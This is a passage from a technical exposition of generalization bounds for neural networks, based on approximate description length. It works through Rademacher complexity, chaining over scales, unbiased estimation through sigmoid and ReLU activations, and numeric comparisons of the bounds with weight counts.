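When description lengths are known only in expectation, we take the median over one more estimate, so k = ⌈log₂(dm)⌉ + 1. The median then fails somewhere with probability below 1/2. The k descriptions have a total expected length of kn⌈16/ε²⌉ bits, and by Markov's inequality their total length reaches twice that with probability at most 1/2. These probabilities sum to less than 1, so some choice of strings avoids both failures. The bound changes only by the extra estimate and a factor of at most 10, which comes from Markov's inequality and the brackets.

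Daniely and Katzhendler's proof contains a mistake at this step. It applies Markov's inequality to each description separately and concludes that the total is too long with probability at most 2^(−k). But a single very long description can make the total too long even if all the others are short. The median argument also requires small variance on every input, as in the 2019 definition, because it is applied to each input separately, but their relaxed condition limits only the average variance over the inputs.

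### From the training inputs to new data

A function on the list is close to h only on the m training inputs, while the generalization gap also depends on new ones. Learning theorists handle this with symmetrization, in which they imagine a second sample of m examples from the same distribution. The true loss is the expected average loss on this second sample, so the expected largest gap in the class is at most the expected largest difference between the average losses on the two samples.

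Since both samples come from the same distribution, swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other leaves all probabilities unchanged. One can flip a coin for each i to decide whether to swap, which multiplies the i-th difference in loss by a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1. Splitting the sum into its two samples again gives

expected largest gap ≤ 2 · E[largest value over h of (1/m) · (s₁ℓ₁(h) + … + s_mℓ_m(h))]

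where ℓ_i(h) is the loss of h on the i-th training example. The expectation on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how well functions in the class can match their losses to random signs. A class that can match any pattern of signs can also fit random noise in the training data.

The right-hand side involves only one sample. For each possible sample, we can hold the examples fixed and vary only the signs, so a cover on those m inputs is enough. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) checked this argument by computer in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. For infinite classes, they needed the largest value over the class to equal the largest value over some countable part of it. This holds when the weights are real numbers and the loss changes continuously with them.

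This is also why the compressor may depend on the m inputs. That dependence doesn't break the rule against choosing a code after seeing the data, because the class is fixed before the data, and the list for any m inputs must contain something close to every function in the class, not only to the trained network. The bound on the list's length must also hold for every possible set of m inputs.

Daniely and Granot use this freedom directly in their 2022 paper. Suppose every function h in a class is within δ of a function h′ that has an n-bit description. The encoder sends a random copy of h′ and then corrects it at a few sample points. It selects the i-th point with probability |h(x_i) − h′(x_i)|, and for each selected point it sends the index and whether to add or subtract 1. These corrections make the mean equal to h at every sample point and raise the variance by at most δ. With δ = 0.001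 and m = 60,000, the encoder selects at most 60 points on average. Each correction takes 16 bits for the index and one for the sign, so together they take at most 1,020 bits on average. The corrections are meaningless at other inputs, which the theorem allows.

The argument so far bounds the expected largest gap. McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with high probability. If losses lie between 0 and B, replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most B/m, and a quantity this insensitive to single examples is rarely far from its mean. Daniely and Granot add B√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) to cover the difference, where δ is now the probability that the bound fails. For B = 1, m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.011. Because the inequality applies to the largest gap in the class, the final bound covers every function at once, including the one that training selects.

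### Adding up the scales

The remaining step is to bound the Rademacher complexity using covers. Each function in the class is close to some entry in a cover, but the approximation error at any single distance is not negligible. Richard Dudley's chaining technique gives a better bound than a single cover by using a series of them, each twice as fine as the one before.

If the loss is L-Lipschitz, a list of functions within ε of every h also gives a list of losses within Lε. For k = 0, 1, 2, …, let α_k = B/2^k, and take a list of N_k losses that covers all the losses in the class at distance α_k. The list for k = 0 contains only zero. For a given h, let g_k be the closest entry on list k. The loss of h is then exactly

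ℓ(h) = (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + … + (g_M − g_(M−1)) + (ℓ(h) − g_M)

Since g_k is within α_k of ℓ(h) and g_(k−1) is within 2α_k, step k has size at most 3α_k. There are at most N_k · N_(k−1) different steps between the two lists, and this is at most N_k². Massart's lemma says that the best match between random signs and N fixed vectors of size at most c is, in expectation, at most c√(2 ln N/m). Step k therefore adds at most

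6α_k√(ln N_k/m)

to the Rademacher complexity. The leftover ℓ(h) − g_M adds at most α_M, whatever the signs are.

The sum above is exact for every h because its last term, the leftover, is the difference between the network's loss and the nearest entry on the finest list. The theorem therefore holds for the original networks, even though the proof counts only copies.

With description length n, ln N_k is at most about nL²/α_k². The factors α_k cancel, and every step adds about 6L√(n/m). As the distance halves, the steps become half as large, but describing them takes four times as many bits, and the square root of four is two. The non-decreasing functions are different, because their description grows only like 1/ε. In the table, the contribution of each distance is ε times the square root of the number of bits:

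| Distance ε | Bits, description length n | Contribution | Bits, non-decreasing functions | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4n | √n | 2 log₂ m | 0.71 √(log₂ m) |
| 1/4 | 16n | √n | 4 log₂ m | 0.50 √(log₂ m) |
| 1/8 | 64n | √n | 8 log₂ m | 0.35 √(log₂ m) |
| 1/16 | 256n | √n | 16 log₂ m | 0.25 √(log₂ m) |

For the non-decreasing functions, the contributions shrink quickly and their sum stays bounded however many distances there are. With approximate description length, each new distance adds the same amount, so the number of distances matters. There is little point in continuing once the leftover B/2^M is down to B√(n/m), which happens at M = ½ log₂(m/n). This number of scales is the source of the factor log m in Daniely and Granot's theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

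gap ≤ C(L + B)√(n/m) · log m + B√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)

for some constant C. The L comes from the equal contributions of the scales. The B comes partly from the leftover, and partly from distances greater than 1, where the bound still allows n bits because there is no such thing as a fraction of a copy. For vector outputs, the median step replaces n with n log(dm). A seed adds its own length only once, since all the copies share it, so n becomes n_s + n log(dm) if the seed has n_s bits.

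Kakade writes the sum over scales as an integral of √(ln N(ε)/m), starting at a small positive distance. With ln N(ε) equal to n/ε², the integrand is proportional to 1/ε, so the integral is logarithmic in the starting distance and would be infinite if it started at zero. The version of Dudley's theorem that Zhang and colleagues checked starts at zero and assumes a finite integral, so it gives no bound here without better covers at small distances. Sonoda and colleagues checked a version with a positive starting distance, which does apply.

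The constants are large. Consider linear functions of 1,000 variables with a weight vector of length at most 10, inputs of length at most 1, and B = L = 1. The formula for one layer gives a description length of n = 6,030 bits, so for ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 603,000 examples. With its constants included, the proof guarantees an expected largest gap below 0.1 only with about 6.3 billion examples. The bound is then a sum over ten scales, each adding just under 0.01.

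A direct calculation gives a far better bound for this simple class. Sonoda and colleagues verified that its Rademacher complexity is at most 10/√m, and a 1-Lipschitz loss does not increase it, so 40,000 examples are enough. The bit count accounts for a factor of about 60 in the difference, and the sum over scales accounts for the rest. Daniely and Granot claim that their bound for linear functions matches the standard ones up to logarithmic factors, and they designed the method for layered functions.

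## Carrying the description through activation functions

Multiplying an unbiased random copy of a vector by a fixed matrix gives an unbiased copy of the product, but applying an activation function usually introduces bias. Daniely and Granot give the example of ρ(x) = x² and a vector X of d independent standard Gaussian numbers (mean 0, variance 1). X is a 1-estimator of the zero vector, and ρ(0) = 0, but every coordinate of ρ(X) has mean 1. If a random number Y has mean y, the mean of Y² is y² plus the variance of Y, so any randomness in the copy makes its square too large on average.

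ReLU, max(0, x), has the same problem. If the true input is 0, ReLU replaces negative errors with 0 and keeps positive ones, so with standard Gaussian noise the output has a mean of about 0.4 instead of 0.

The bias has the same sign in every coordinate, so it builds up in the next layer. Suppose d = 10,000 and the next neuron computes (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d. With squared coordinates as inputs, its output has mean 100 instead of 0, and a standard deviation of only 1.4. Averaging k copies before squaring lowers the bias to 100/k, but never to zero.

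### Multiplying independent copies

For ρ(x) = x², the decoder can multiply two independent copies, X₁ and X₂, instead of squaring one. Each copy has mean x, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so X₁X₂ has mean x². Suppose a copy of 0.3 is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Squaring it leaves it unchanged, so the mean is still 0.3. The product of two independent copies is 1 only if both are 1, which happens with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so its mean is 0.09.

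For vectors, the decoder multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The variance must again be small in every direction. Let e₁ = X₁ − x and e₂ = X₂ − x be the errors of two σ-estimators. Then

X₁X₂ − x² = x·e₁ + x·e₂ + e₁·e₂

The three terms are uncorrelated, because the errors are independent and have mean zero, so their variances add. Suppose no coordinate of x exceeds b in absolute value, and take a unit vector u. The inner product of u with x·e₁ equals the inner product of e₁ with the vector of products u_i x_i. That vector has length at most b, so the variance is at most b²σ². The same holds for x·e₂. For the last term, hold e₁ fixed. The variance is then at most σ² times the sum of the squares of u_i e₁ᵢ, and this sum has mean at most σ². The total is at most

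2b²σ² + σ⁴ = (σ² + b²)² − b⁴

For two Gaussian copies of the zero vector, this gives a variance of 1, now with the right mean. Daniely and Granot prove more generally that a product of k copies has variance at most (σ² + b²)^k − b^(2k).

This extends to any polynomial a₀ + a₁x + … + a_k x^k. The decoder computes

a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₁X₂ + … + a_k X₁X₂⋯X_k

The terms of a polynomial of degree k share their copies, so the polynomial takes k copies, or kn bits if each copy takes n. (Daniely and Granot's simplified lemma gives the length as n bits, which leaves out the factor k.) Sharing makes the terms correlated, but the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. If b and σ are both 1/2, every product has a standard deviation of at most 1/2. The standard deviation of the whole sum is then also at most 1/2, as long as the absolute values of a₁, …, a_k add up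 to at most 1.

Both the numbers and their errors have to be small. With b = σ = 1, the bound on the variance of a product of ten copies is 1,023.

### Cutting off an infinite series at random

No fixed number of copies is enough for an unbiased estimate of the sigmoid, because the sigmoid is not a polynomial. Suppose each copy is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Anything computed from k copies has a mean that is a polynomial in q of degree at most k, so the mean cannot match the sigmoid of q for every q. *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (Cesa-Bianchi, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2010) explains this obstacle and a way around it for learners that see only noisy measurements of each example and need unbiased estimates of nonlinear functions.

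The way around it is to use a random number of copies. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues trace the technique to a little-known paper from the early 1960s. Write the function as an infinite series a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, and choose a number N that equals j with probability 1/2^(j+1). Then output the single term

2^(N+1) · a_N · X₁X₂⋯X_N

Term j is chosen with probability 1/2^(j+1) and multiplied by 2^(j+1) when chosen, so the mean equals the full infinite series. The procedure uses one copy on average.

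A layer with d neurons needs more care. One random choice decides which terms to leave out in all d coordinates, so the resulting errors can all point the same way, and the standard deviation in that direction can grow like √d. Daniely and Granot therefore always include the early terms, which are the large ones, and randomize only the rest:

- They always include terms 1 to ⌈log₃(d)/2⌉.
- They include each later term j with probability 4^(−j) and multiply it by 4^j when they do.

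To see why this cut-off works, suppose that |a_j| ≤ B^j for some constant B (unrelated to the bound on the loss) and that √(σ² + b²) ≤ 1/(6B). Each coordinate of a_j x^j is then at most 6^(−j), so the vector has length at most √d/6^j. Including the term only with probability 4^(−j) adds a standard deviation of at most 2^j times that length, or √d/3^j. Since 3^(log₃(d)/2) = √d, these deviations sum to at most 1/2 over the terms after the cut-off. The noise in the copies adds at most another 1/2, so the result is a 1-estimator.

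For d = 10,000, the decoder always uses the first five terms. The sixth term appears in about one of every 4,096 descriptions, and the expected number of copies is barely above five.

Estimators of this type draw a random number R of copies and include all terms up to R, each reweighted for its chance of appearing. Chopin, Crucinio and Singh (2024), in *Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions*, found that if term j uses only the first j copies, the variance does not fall to zero as the average number of copies grows. They instead compute each product many times, starting from a different copy each time, and average the results. The variance then falls almost in inverse proportion to the average number of copies. Daniely and Granot average complete independent estimates instead of reusing copies in this way.

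### A seed to expand around

The series above works only for values close to zero, but a neuron's input can be large. The sigmoid of 5 is 0.993. Its Taylor series around 0 begins

1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 − 17x⁷/80,640

At x = 5 these terms sum to about −10.8, and adding more terms makes the approximation worse, because the series converges only for x between −π and π.

Daniely and Granot solve this by expanding around a nearby point instead of zero. Let h(x) be the vector that enters the activation function when the network's input is x. The encoder first sends a non-random function h̃ that is within ε of h in every coordinate on all m inputs. This is the seed. The decoder then uses the Taylor series of ρ around h̃(x) and replaces the powers of h(x) − h̃(x) with products

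(X₁ − h̃(x)) · (X₂ − h̃(x)) ⋯ (X_j − h̃(x))

where X₁, X₂, … are independent copies of h(x). The mean is exactly ρ(h(x)), even though the seed itself is only approximate. An error in the seed changes the distance that the series has to cover, and the copies supply that distance correctly on average.

The median argument from the covering-number proof guarantees that a suitable seed exists. The encoder has access to both h and the m inputs, so it can search for one.

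The seed is long, but its length counts only once because all the copies share it. Daniely and Granot say it is unclear whether seeds are necessary.

In statistics, Chopin and colleagues report that such estimators are also very sensitive to the choice of expansion point. For example, the series for estimating 1/m from noisy measurements of a positive number m diverges unless the expansion point is greater than m/2. The statistician has to choose this point without knowing m, whereas Daniely and Granot's encoder has access to the exact values and only has to send the decoder enough bits to locate them roughly.

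### Which activations qualify, and the cost

Since the seed can lie anywhere, the Taylor coefficients have to be small around every point. Daniely and Granot call an activation function strongly bounded if there is a constant B such that, for every j ≥ 1, its jth derivative is everywhere at most

j! · B^j

in absolute value. The jth Taylor coefficient is the jth derivative divided by j!, so it is at most B^j around any point.

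The sigmoid meets this condition. The proof extends the sigmoid to complex numbers and uses Cauchy's integral formula, which bounds all the derivatives at a point by the function's size on a circle around that point. On a circle of radius 1 around any real number, the sigmoid's absolute value is at most 1/cos(1) ≈ 1.85. Its jth derivative is therefore at most 1.85 · j!, so B = 1.85 is enough. The derivative of the smoothed ReLU, ln(1 + e^x), is the sigmoid, so the same estimate shows that B = 1 is enough for the smoothed ReLU.

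ReLU does not qualify because it has no derivative at 0. A smoothed version can approximate it, but the number of bits rises quickly as the approximation gets sharper. The function ln(1 + e^(sx))/s is within ln(2)/s of ReLU everywhere, but B has to grow in proportion to s, and the number of bits grows with B². Getting within 0.01 of ReLU takes s ≈ 69 and B ≈ 22, which requires almost 500 times as many bits as B = 1.

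Suppose a class has a seed of n_s bits and a random part of n bits. After a strongly bounded activation function, the two parts take

- seed: n_s + O(nB² log(md)) bits
- random part: O(nB² log d) bits

The factor B² appears because the series needs accurate copies. Daniely and Granot choose σ² = ε² = 1/(72B²), so each copy in the products averages 72B² original copies. The factor log d comes from the terms the decoder always includes, and log(md) comes from the medians in the seed.

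A random copy of the earlier 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which has Frobenius norm at most 10 and acts on inputs of length at most 1, takes 10,050 bits. When ln(1 + e^x) follows the matrix, the decoder needs four averages of 72 such copies each, so the random part takes about 2.9 million bits. For m = 60,000, the seed is a median of 26 estimates, each an average of 1,152 copies, and takes about 300 million bits. Rounding every weight to a grid would give an equally good seed in about 12 million bits.

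The median construction gives a shorter description than rounding every weight only for larger matrices. For a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix with the same norm, it takes about 445 million bits, while rounding takes 1.4 billion. Its description length grows slowly with the size of the matrix, but because of the constants, the matrix may have to be very large before the construction saves bits.

### Handling ReLU with several levels of accuracy

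A kink in the activation function is a serious obstacle for any method that gives the decoder only independent copies. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues cite a result that, when every copy is 0 or 1, a function f must be continuously differentiable to have an unbiased estimator for which both the estimate and the number of copies used have finite variance. ReLU fails this condition because of its kink at zero. But the encoder has access to the true weights, so it can occasionally send the decoder information that the copies do not contain.

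Daniely and Granot use this in their 2022 paper on networks with one hidden layer. Their method works for any element-wise Lipschitz activation ρ, meaning that ρ acts on each neuron separately and magnifies a change in its input by at most a constant factor. We take that factor to be 1, as it is for ReLU.

For a hidden neuron with weights w and reference weights w⁰, training changes the pre-activation ⟨w, x⟩ by at most Δ, the length of the longest input x times the length of w − w⁰. The goal is to describe the resulting change in the neuron's output, ρ(⟨w, x⟩) − ρ(⟨w⁰, x⟩).

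The method uses random copies of w at k levels of accuracy. At level i, the copy ŵ_i is an average of enough sketches that ⟨ŵ_i, x⟩ has variance at most Δ²/2^i, so each level takes twice as many sketches as the one before. Let A_i be the mean of ρ(⟨ŵ_i, x⟩). This mean is biased, but because ρ is Lipschitz, it is within Δ/2^(i/2) of the correct value. The desired change is exactly

[A₁ − ρ(⟨w⁰, x⟩)] + [A₂ − A₁] + … + [A_k − A_(k−1)] + [ρ(⟨w, x⟩) − A_k]

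because everything between the first and last values cancels. The encoder describes only one of these brackets, chosen at random:

1. With probability 1/2 it sends ŵ₁, and the decoder outputs 2 · [ρ(⟨ŵ₁, x⟩) − ρ(⟨w⁰, x⟩)].
2. For each i from 2 to k, with probability 2^(−i), it sends independent copies ŵ_i and ŵ_(i−1), and the decoder outputs 2^i · [ρ(⟨ŵ_i, x⟩) − ρ(⟨ŵ_(i−1), x⟩)].
3. With the remaining probability, 2^(−k), it sends an estimate of the final bracket at each of the m inputs, and the decoder multiplies this correction by 2^k.

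Each multiplier cancels the probability of its bracket, so the mean is the whole sum, which is the correct change.

For example, suppose ρ is ReLU, Δ = 1, k = 4, ⟨w, x⟩ = ⟨w⁰, x⟩ = 0, and the copies have Gaussian errors. The biased means A₁ to A₄ are then 0.282, 0.199, 0.141 and 0.100. The five brackets are 0.282, −0.083, −0.058, −0.041 and −0.100, which sum to 0, as expected.

For the variance, it is enough to bound the mean square of the output. Bracket i appears with probability 2^(−i) and gets multiplied by 2^i, so it contributes 2^i times the mean square of the difference between two activations. Since ρ is Lipschitz, this difference is no larger than the difference between the inputs ⟨ŵ_i, x⟩ and ⟨ŵ_(i−1), x⟩. These are independent and have the same mean, so their squared difference is on average at most

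Δ²/2^i + Δ²/2^(i−1) = 3Δ²/2^i

Each of these levels therefore contributes at most 3Δ², as does the first level. The correction contributes at most 2Δ² if its estimates have variance at most Δ²/2^k, so the total is at most (3k + 2)Δ².

Similarly, the expected number of bits for each level is the same as for a single sketch, up to a constant factor. Sending the copies at level i takes about 2^i times as many bits as a single sketch, but the encoder sends them with probability only 2^(−i). The correction takes order m bits, or a few for each input. Daniely and Granot choose k = log₂ m, so the encoder sends the correction with probability 1/m, which adds only a few bits on average.

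Here are the numbers for m = 60,000 and k = 16, leaving aside the noise from rounding to whole numbers:

| What the encoder sends | Probability | Size if sent | Expected size | Contribution to the variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1/2 | 4 sketches | 2 sketches | 3Δ² |
| Level 2 | 1/4 | 12 sketches | 3 sketches | 3Δ² |
| Level 8 | 1/256 | 768 sketches | 3 sketches | 3Δ² |
| Level 16 | 1/65,536 | 196,608 sketches | 3 sketches | 3Δ² |
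| Correction | 1/65,536 | 60,000 numbers | 0.9 numbers | 2Δ² |

One description takes 47 sketches on average and has variance at most 50Δ². Reducing the variance to 1 takes about 50Δ² descriptions, or 2,350Δ² sketches. The same neuron without an activation function would need only about 2Δ² sketches, so handling ReLU this way takes over a thousand times as many. The number of sketches per description and the variance both grow in proportion to the number of levels, so the total number of sketches grows like log² m.

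### Why the levels have to stop

Every level adds the same expected number of bits and the same amount of variance, so both totals would be infinite with infinitely many levels. The correction lets us stop after log₂ m levels without leaving bias.

Daniely and Katzhendler use the same technique in a setting where it needs no correction. They start from a class of functions with values between 0 and 1. For some small a > 0, the class has a cover of 2^(d/ε^(2−a)) functions at every distance ε, where d measures the size of the class. They take covers at distances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and write a function as the sum of the steps from each cover to the next. The encoder sends either one reweighted step, chosen at random, or nothing.

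When a > 0, both the expected number of bits and the variance shrink by a factor of 2^(a/2) from one step to the next, so the infinite sums converge, whereas with a = 0 every step would again add the same expected number of bits. The approximate description length for a > 0 is then of order d, with a constant that depends on a. The non-decreasing functions from the covering-number example have a = 1 and d of order log m, so theirs is of order log m.

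### From one neuron to a network

A network with one hidden layer outputs the sum of v_i · ρ(⟨w_i, x⟩) over its neurons, where v_i is the weight that connects neuron i to the output. The encoder describes the neurons independently, so their variances add. Describing neuron i with a variance of order v_i² takes a number of bits proportional to the squared distance between w_i and its reference weights, up to logarithmic factors. The total variance is then of order ‖v‖², and the total length is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of W − W⁰. The width of the layer appears only in logarithms, because the encoder can usually send the empty string for a neuron whose weights hardly changed during training.

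The remaining part is the output the network would have with its reference weights in the hidden layer. The decoder has these weights, so this part is linear in v, and the encoder can sketch v as usual.

The two methods suit different networks:

| | Taylor series with a seed | Levels with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | Strongly bounded, such as the sigmoid and ln(1 + e^x) | Any element-wise Lipschitz function, including ReLU |
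| Depth | Any fixed number of layers | One hidden layer |
| Factor on the random part | Order B² log d | Order log² m |
| Additional cost | A seed, longer than the original random part by a factor of order B² log(md) | No seed |

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, criticize the 2022 bound as hard to compute for an actual network because its constants and logarithmic factors are hard to track. They group neurons by how far their weights have moved, then bound the Rademacher complexity directly, without random copies. Their bound also covers any Lipschitz activation, but again only with one hidden layer.

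The method with levels is hard to extend to deeper networks because the next layer needs an entire vector with small variance in every direction. Suppose d ReLU neurons all have a true input of 0, and their copies have Gaussian errors. Going from one level to the next shifts the mean by the same amount in all d coordinates. If the encoder chooses one level for the whole layer, the variance along the direction (1, …, 1)/√d is proportional to d. If it chooses a level for each neuron, it may have to send new copies of the earlier layers for each one.

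The Taylor series has a similar problem, but its terms shrink so fast that always including about log₃(d)/2 of them is enough. The shift between levels shrinks only by a factor of √2 each time, which exactly offsets the growing multiplier, so every level adds the same large variance. Daniely and Granot leave deeper networks as an open question, but they believe similar bounds are possible for any element-wise Lipschitz activation.

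## Putting the layers together and reading the result

We build the description of a deep network one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each step takes a random description of the layers so far and adds one weight matrix and one activation. Once we know how many bits a single step adds, we can apply that result at each layer to get the count for the whole network.

### Adding a weight matrix

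Let h be the function that the layers so far compute, and suppose that a random copy of h with variance at most 1 in every direction takes n bits. The next layer multiplies the output of h by a matrix W with d₂ rows and d₁ columns, spectral norm at most r and Frobenius norm at most R. Let B be the greatest length this layer's input can have.

Daniely and Granot's encoder sends two things:

1. k₁ independent copies of h, which the decoder averages. At a given input, let z be the true output of h and ẑ the average of the copies.
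2. k₂ independent sketches of W, which the decoder averages to get Ŵ.

The decoder outputs Ŵẑ, and its error splits into two parts:

Ŵẑ − Wz = (Ŵ − W)ẑ + W(ẑ − z)

The sketches are independent of the copies of h, so both parts have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and their variances add. The second part is the old error after a fixed linear map, so its variance is at most r²/k₁. The first part is the error of the sketches acting on the vector ẑ. Its variance is at most (1/4 + 2R²)/k₂ times the mean squared length of ẑ, and

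E‖ẑ‖² = ‖z‖² + E‖ẑ − z‖² ≤ B² + d₁/k₁

The term d₁/k₁ is one source of the factor d in the final bound. A copy of h may be off by about 1 in each of its d₁ coordinates, so the error vector has length about √d₁. This error matters little when a fixed matrix multiplies the copy. But a random matrix with its own errors multiplies the whole vector, including the error in the copy, so it needs more sketches to compensate.

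With k₁ = ⌈2r²⌉ + 1 and k₂ = 2(d₁ + B²)(2R² + 1), rounded up, each part has variance at most 1/2. The new description takes

n · O(r² + 1) + O((d₁ + B²)(R² + 1) log(Rd₁d₂ + 1)) bits

Averaging more copies of h would shrink d₁/k₁ but not B², which is usually just as large. If 1,000 sigmoid neurons all output about 1/2, the layer's output has length about 16, so B² is about 250.

For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with r = 1, R = 5 and B² = 1,000, the encoder needs three copies of h and 204,000 sketches. At 48 bits each, the sketches take 9.8 million bits. Randomly rounding each of the one million weights to a grid would take about 6 million bits. The grid only has to cover the range from −1 to 1, because no entry can exceed the spectral norm. The sketches save nothing at this size, but their number grows only in proportion to d, while the number of weights grows like d².

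### Why the reference matrix costs no bits

With a reference matrix W⁰, the encoder sketches only the change W − W⁰, and R bounds the Frobenius norm of that change. The decoder itself multiplies its copy of h by W⁰.

The reference matrix does lengthen the description indirectly. It magnifies the errors in the copy of h, so the encoder has to send about ‖W⁰‖² times as many copies, where ‖W⁰‖ is the spectral norm. The length does not depend on the Frobenius norm of W⁰. This suits random initial weights, since a d × d matrix with independent entries of variance 1/d has a spectral norm of only about 2.

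The bound holds for any W⁰ that does not depend on the training data. W⁰ can be the random initial weights, or weights from earlier training on separate data, if their spectral norms are small enough. Using the trained weights as W⁰ is not allowed, since R would then be zero for any network.

Strictly, R must also be fixed in advance, but we learn how far the weights moved only after training. The usual remedy is to apply the theorem for R = 1, 2, 3, ... and allow the bound for each R to fail with probability δ/(R(R + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ. For R = 5, δ = 0.05, m = 60,000 and a loss between 0 and 1, this raises the confidence term from 0.011 to 0.015.

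### The theorem for deep networks

An activation function multiplies the random part of the description by a factor of order log d. It also adds a seed, longer than the random part by a factor of order log(md). For three layers of width d with constant spectral norms, inputs of length at most √d, and R ≥ 1, the orders of magnitude are:

| After | Random part | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix and activation | dR² log² d | dR² log d · log(md) |
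| Second matrix and activation | dR² log³ d | dR² log² d · log(md) |
| Output matrix | dR² log³ d | dR² log² d · log(md) |

Each matrix adds only about dR² log d new bits. The powers of log d build up because each copy of a layer contains many copies of the layer below it.

Daniely and Granot's theorem covers networks of t layers under these conditions:

- The depth t is constant, and the widest layer (or the input) has d coordinates.
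- The inputs have length at most √d, which includes all inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1.
- The activation function is strongly bounded.
- For every layer, the reference matrix and the change from it have spectral norm at most a constant r, and the change has Frobenius norm at most R.

The approximate description length is then of order dR², up to powers of log d that grow with depth. For a bounded Lipschitz loss, the sample complexity is of order

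dR²/ε²

again up to logarithms. Daniely and Katzhendler restate the bit count as a single number, dR² · O(log^t d) · log(md). This has one more factor of log d than the seed in the table, because the theorem allows for an activation after every matrix, and the network has none after the last.

The constant depends on t, r and the activation function, and it can be enormous for deep networks, so the assumption of constant depth is a real restriction. Each layer multiplies the existing bit count by a constant times r² + ‖W⁰‖² + 1. If r = 1 and ‖W⁰‖ = 2, this sum is 6, and ten layers multiply the count by about 60 million, leaving aside the per-layer constant.

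### How large R is

The Frobenius norm of a matrix with d columns is at most √d times its spectral norm. If the spectral norm is constant, R² is therefore at most of order d, and dR² is at most of the same order as the number of weights. Typical weights have R of about √d when R is measured from zero, so dR² ≈ d², which is no improvement on the number of weights. R can be far smaller, and dR² with it, if R is measured from initialization. The idea of measuring from a reference matrix comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, who used a different norm.

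An untrained network shows why it matters where the weights are measured from. Its random weights are independent of the data, so its generalization gap is of order 1/√m at any width. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, proved that the product of its squared Frobenius norms grows at least like the width to the power t − 2, up to logarithms. A bound based on that product therefore gets worse as the network gets wider, whereas R, if measured from initialization, is zero at every width.

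Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks with four hidden layers on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance from initialization, taken over all layers together, mostly stayed constant or fell as the layers got wider, though it rose slightly in some very wide networks. It was larger when some labels were wrong, so memorizing noise moved the weights further.

Lei and Xie found something similar in 2026 in networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 262,144 neurons, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens. For each neuron, they multiplied the distance its weights moved during training by the size of its output weight, then added up the results. The total hardly changed with width and was far below the total they got by using the distance of each neuron's weights from zero instead.

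In the 2019 experiments, however, the distance grew with the number of training examples, typically at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4. If R grows at these rates, √(dR²/m) falls only like m^(−0.25) or m^(−0.1), instead of m^(−0.5). Ten times as much data would then lower the bound by a factor of 1.8 or 1.3, rather than 3.2.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, Daniely and Granot's 2022 paper gives a bound that shows how each quantity enters. The sample complexity is of order

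L²B²r²(R² + ‖W⁰‖²)/ε²

up to a factor that is cubic in logarithms. L is the Lipschitz constant of the element-wise activation function, and B is now the length of the longest network input. The length of the vector of output weights is at most r. The hidden weights W lie within Frobenius distance R of their reference W⁰. The output weights are measured from zero, and Lei and Xie note that for this layer the two ways of measuring give similar values in practice.

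The R² term comes from describing how the hidden neurons changed, which takes about L²B²r²R² bits. The ‖W⁰‖² term comes from sketching the output weights. Their inputs are the activations of the reference hidden layer, which have length at most LB‖W⁰‖ if the activation function is zero at zero, so these sketches take about L²B²r²‖W⁰‖² bits. If the activation function is not zero at zero, the encoder can send the resulting constant separately in a logarithmic number of bits.

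The two theorems agree where both apply. If each input coordinate is between −1 and 1, B² is at most d. With L, r and ‖W⁰‖ constant and R ≥ 1, the 2022 bound then becomes dR²/ε², the same as the 2019 bound.

The two bounds differ when the inputs are short or the hidden layer is wide. The 2019 bound has a factor of d, the largest width in the network. For inputs of length 1, the 2022 bound has no such factor, because the decoder never multiplies a noisy hidden layer by a noisy matrix. The width of the hidden layer appears explicitly only in logarithms, though it can also affect the bound through ‖W⁰‖. With T neurons, d inputs (d now being the number of inputs) and entries of variance 1/d, the spectral norm is about 1 + √(T/d), so a hidden layer with 100 times as many neurons as inputs has ‖W⁰‖ ≈ 11.

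### What the numbers look like

Take a network with three layers, d = 1,000, R = 5 and m = 60,000. It has about 2 million weights, and dR² is 25,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap would be about √(25,000/60,000) ≈ 0.65. This is already too large to be very useful, and a gap of 0.1 would require 2.5 million examples.

In base 2, log³ d is about 990 and log(md) is about 26, so the logarithmic factors raise the count to about 6 × 10⁸ even if the unknown constant is 1. This count is about 320 times the number of weights, and it makes the bound on the gap about 100.

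The comparison improves with width. The table keeps R, t and m the same and sets the constant to 1. The last column leaves out the unnecessary activation after the output matrix.

| Width d | Weights | dR² | Theorem's count | Without the last activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 6.4 × 10⁷ |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
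| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 7.1 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 10,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.3 × 10¹² |

The theorem's count falls below the number of weights at a width of about 5 million, and the count in the last column does so at about 115,000. If each weight counts as 32 bits, as in an ordinary stored model, these widths drop to about 45,000 and 1,000.

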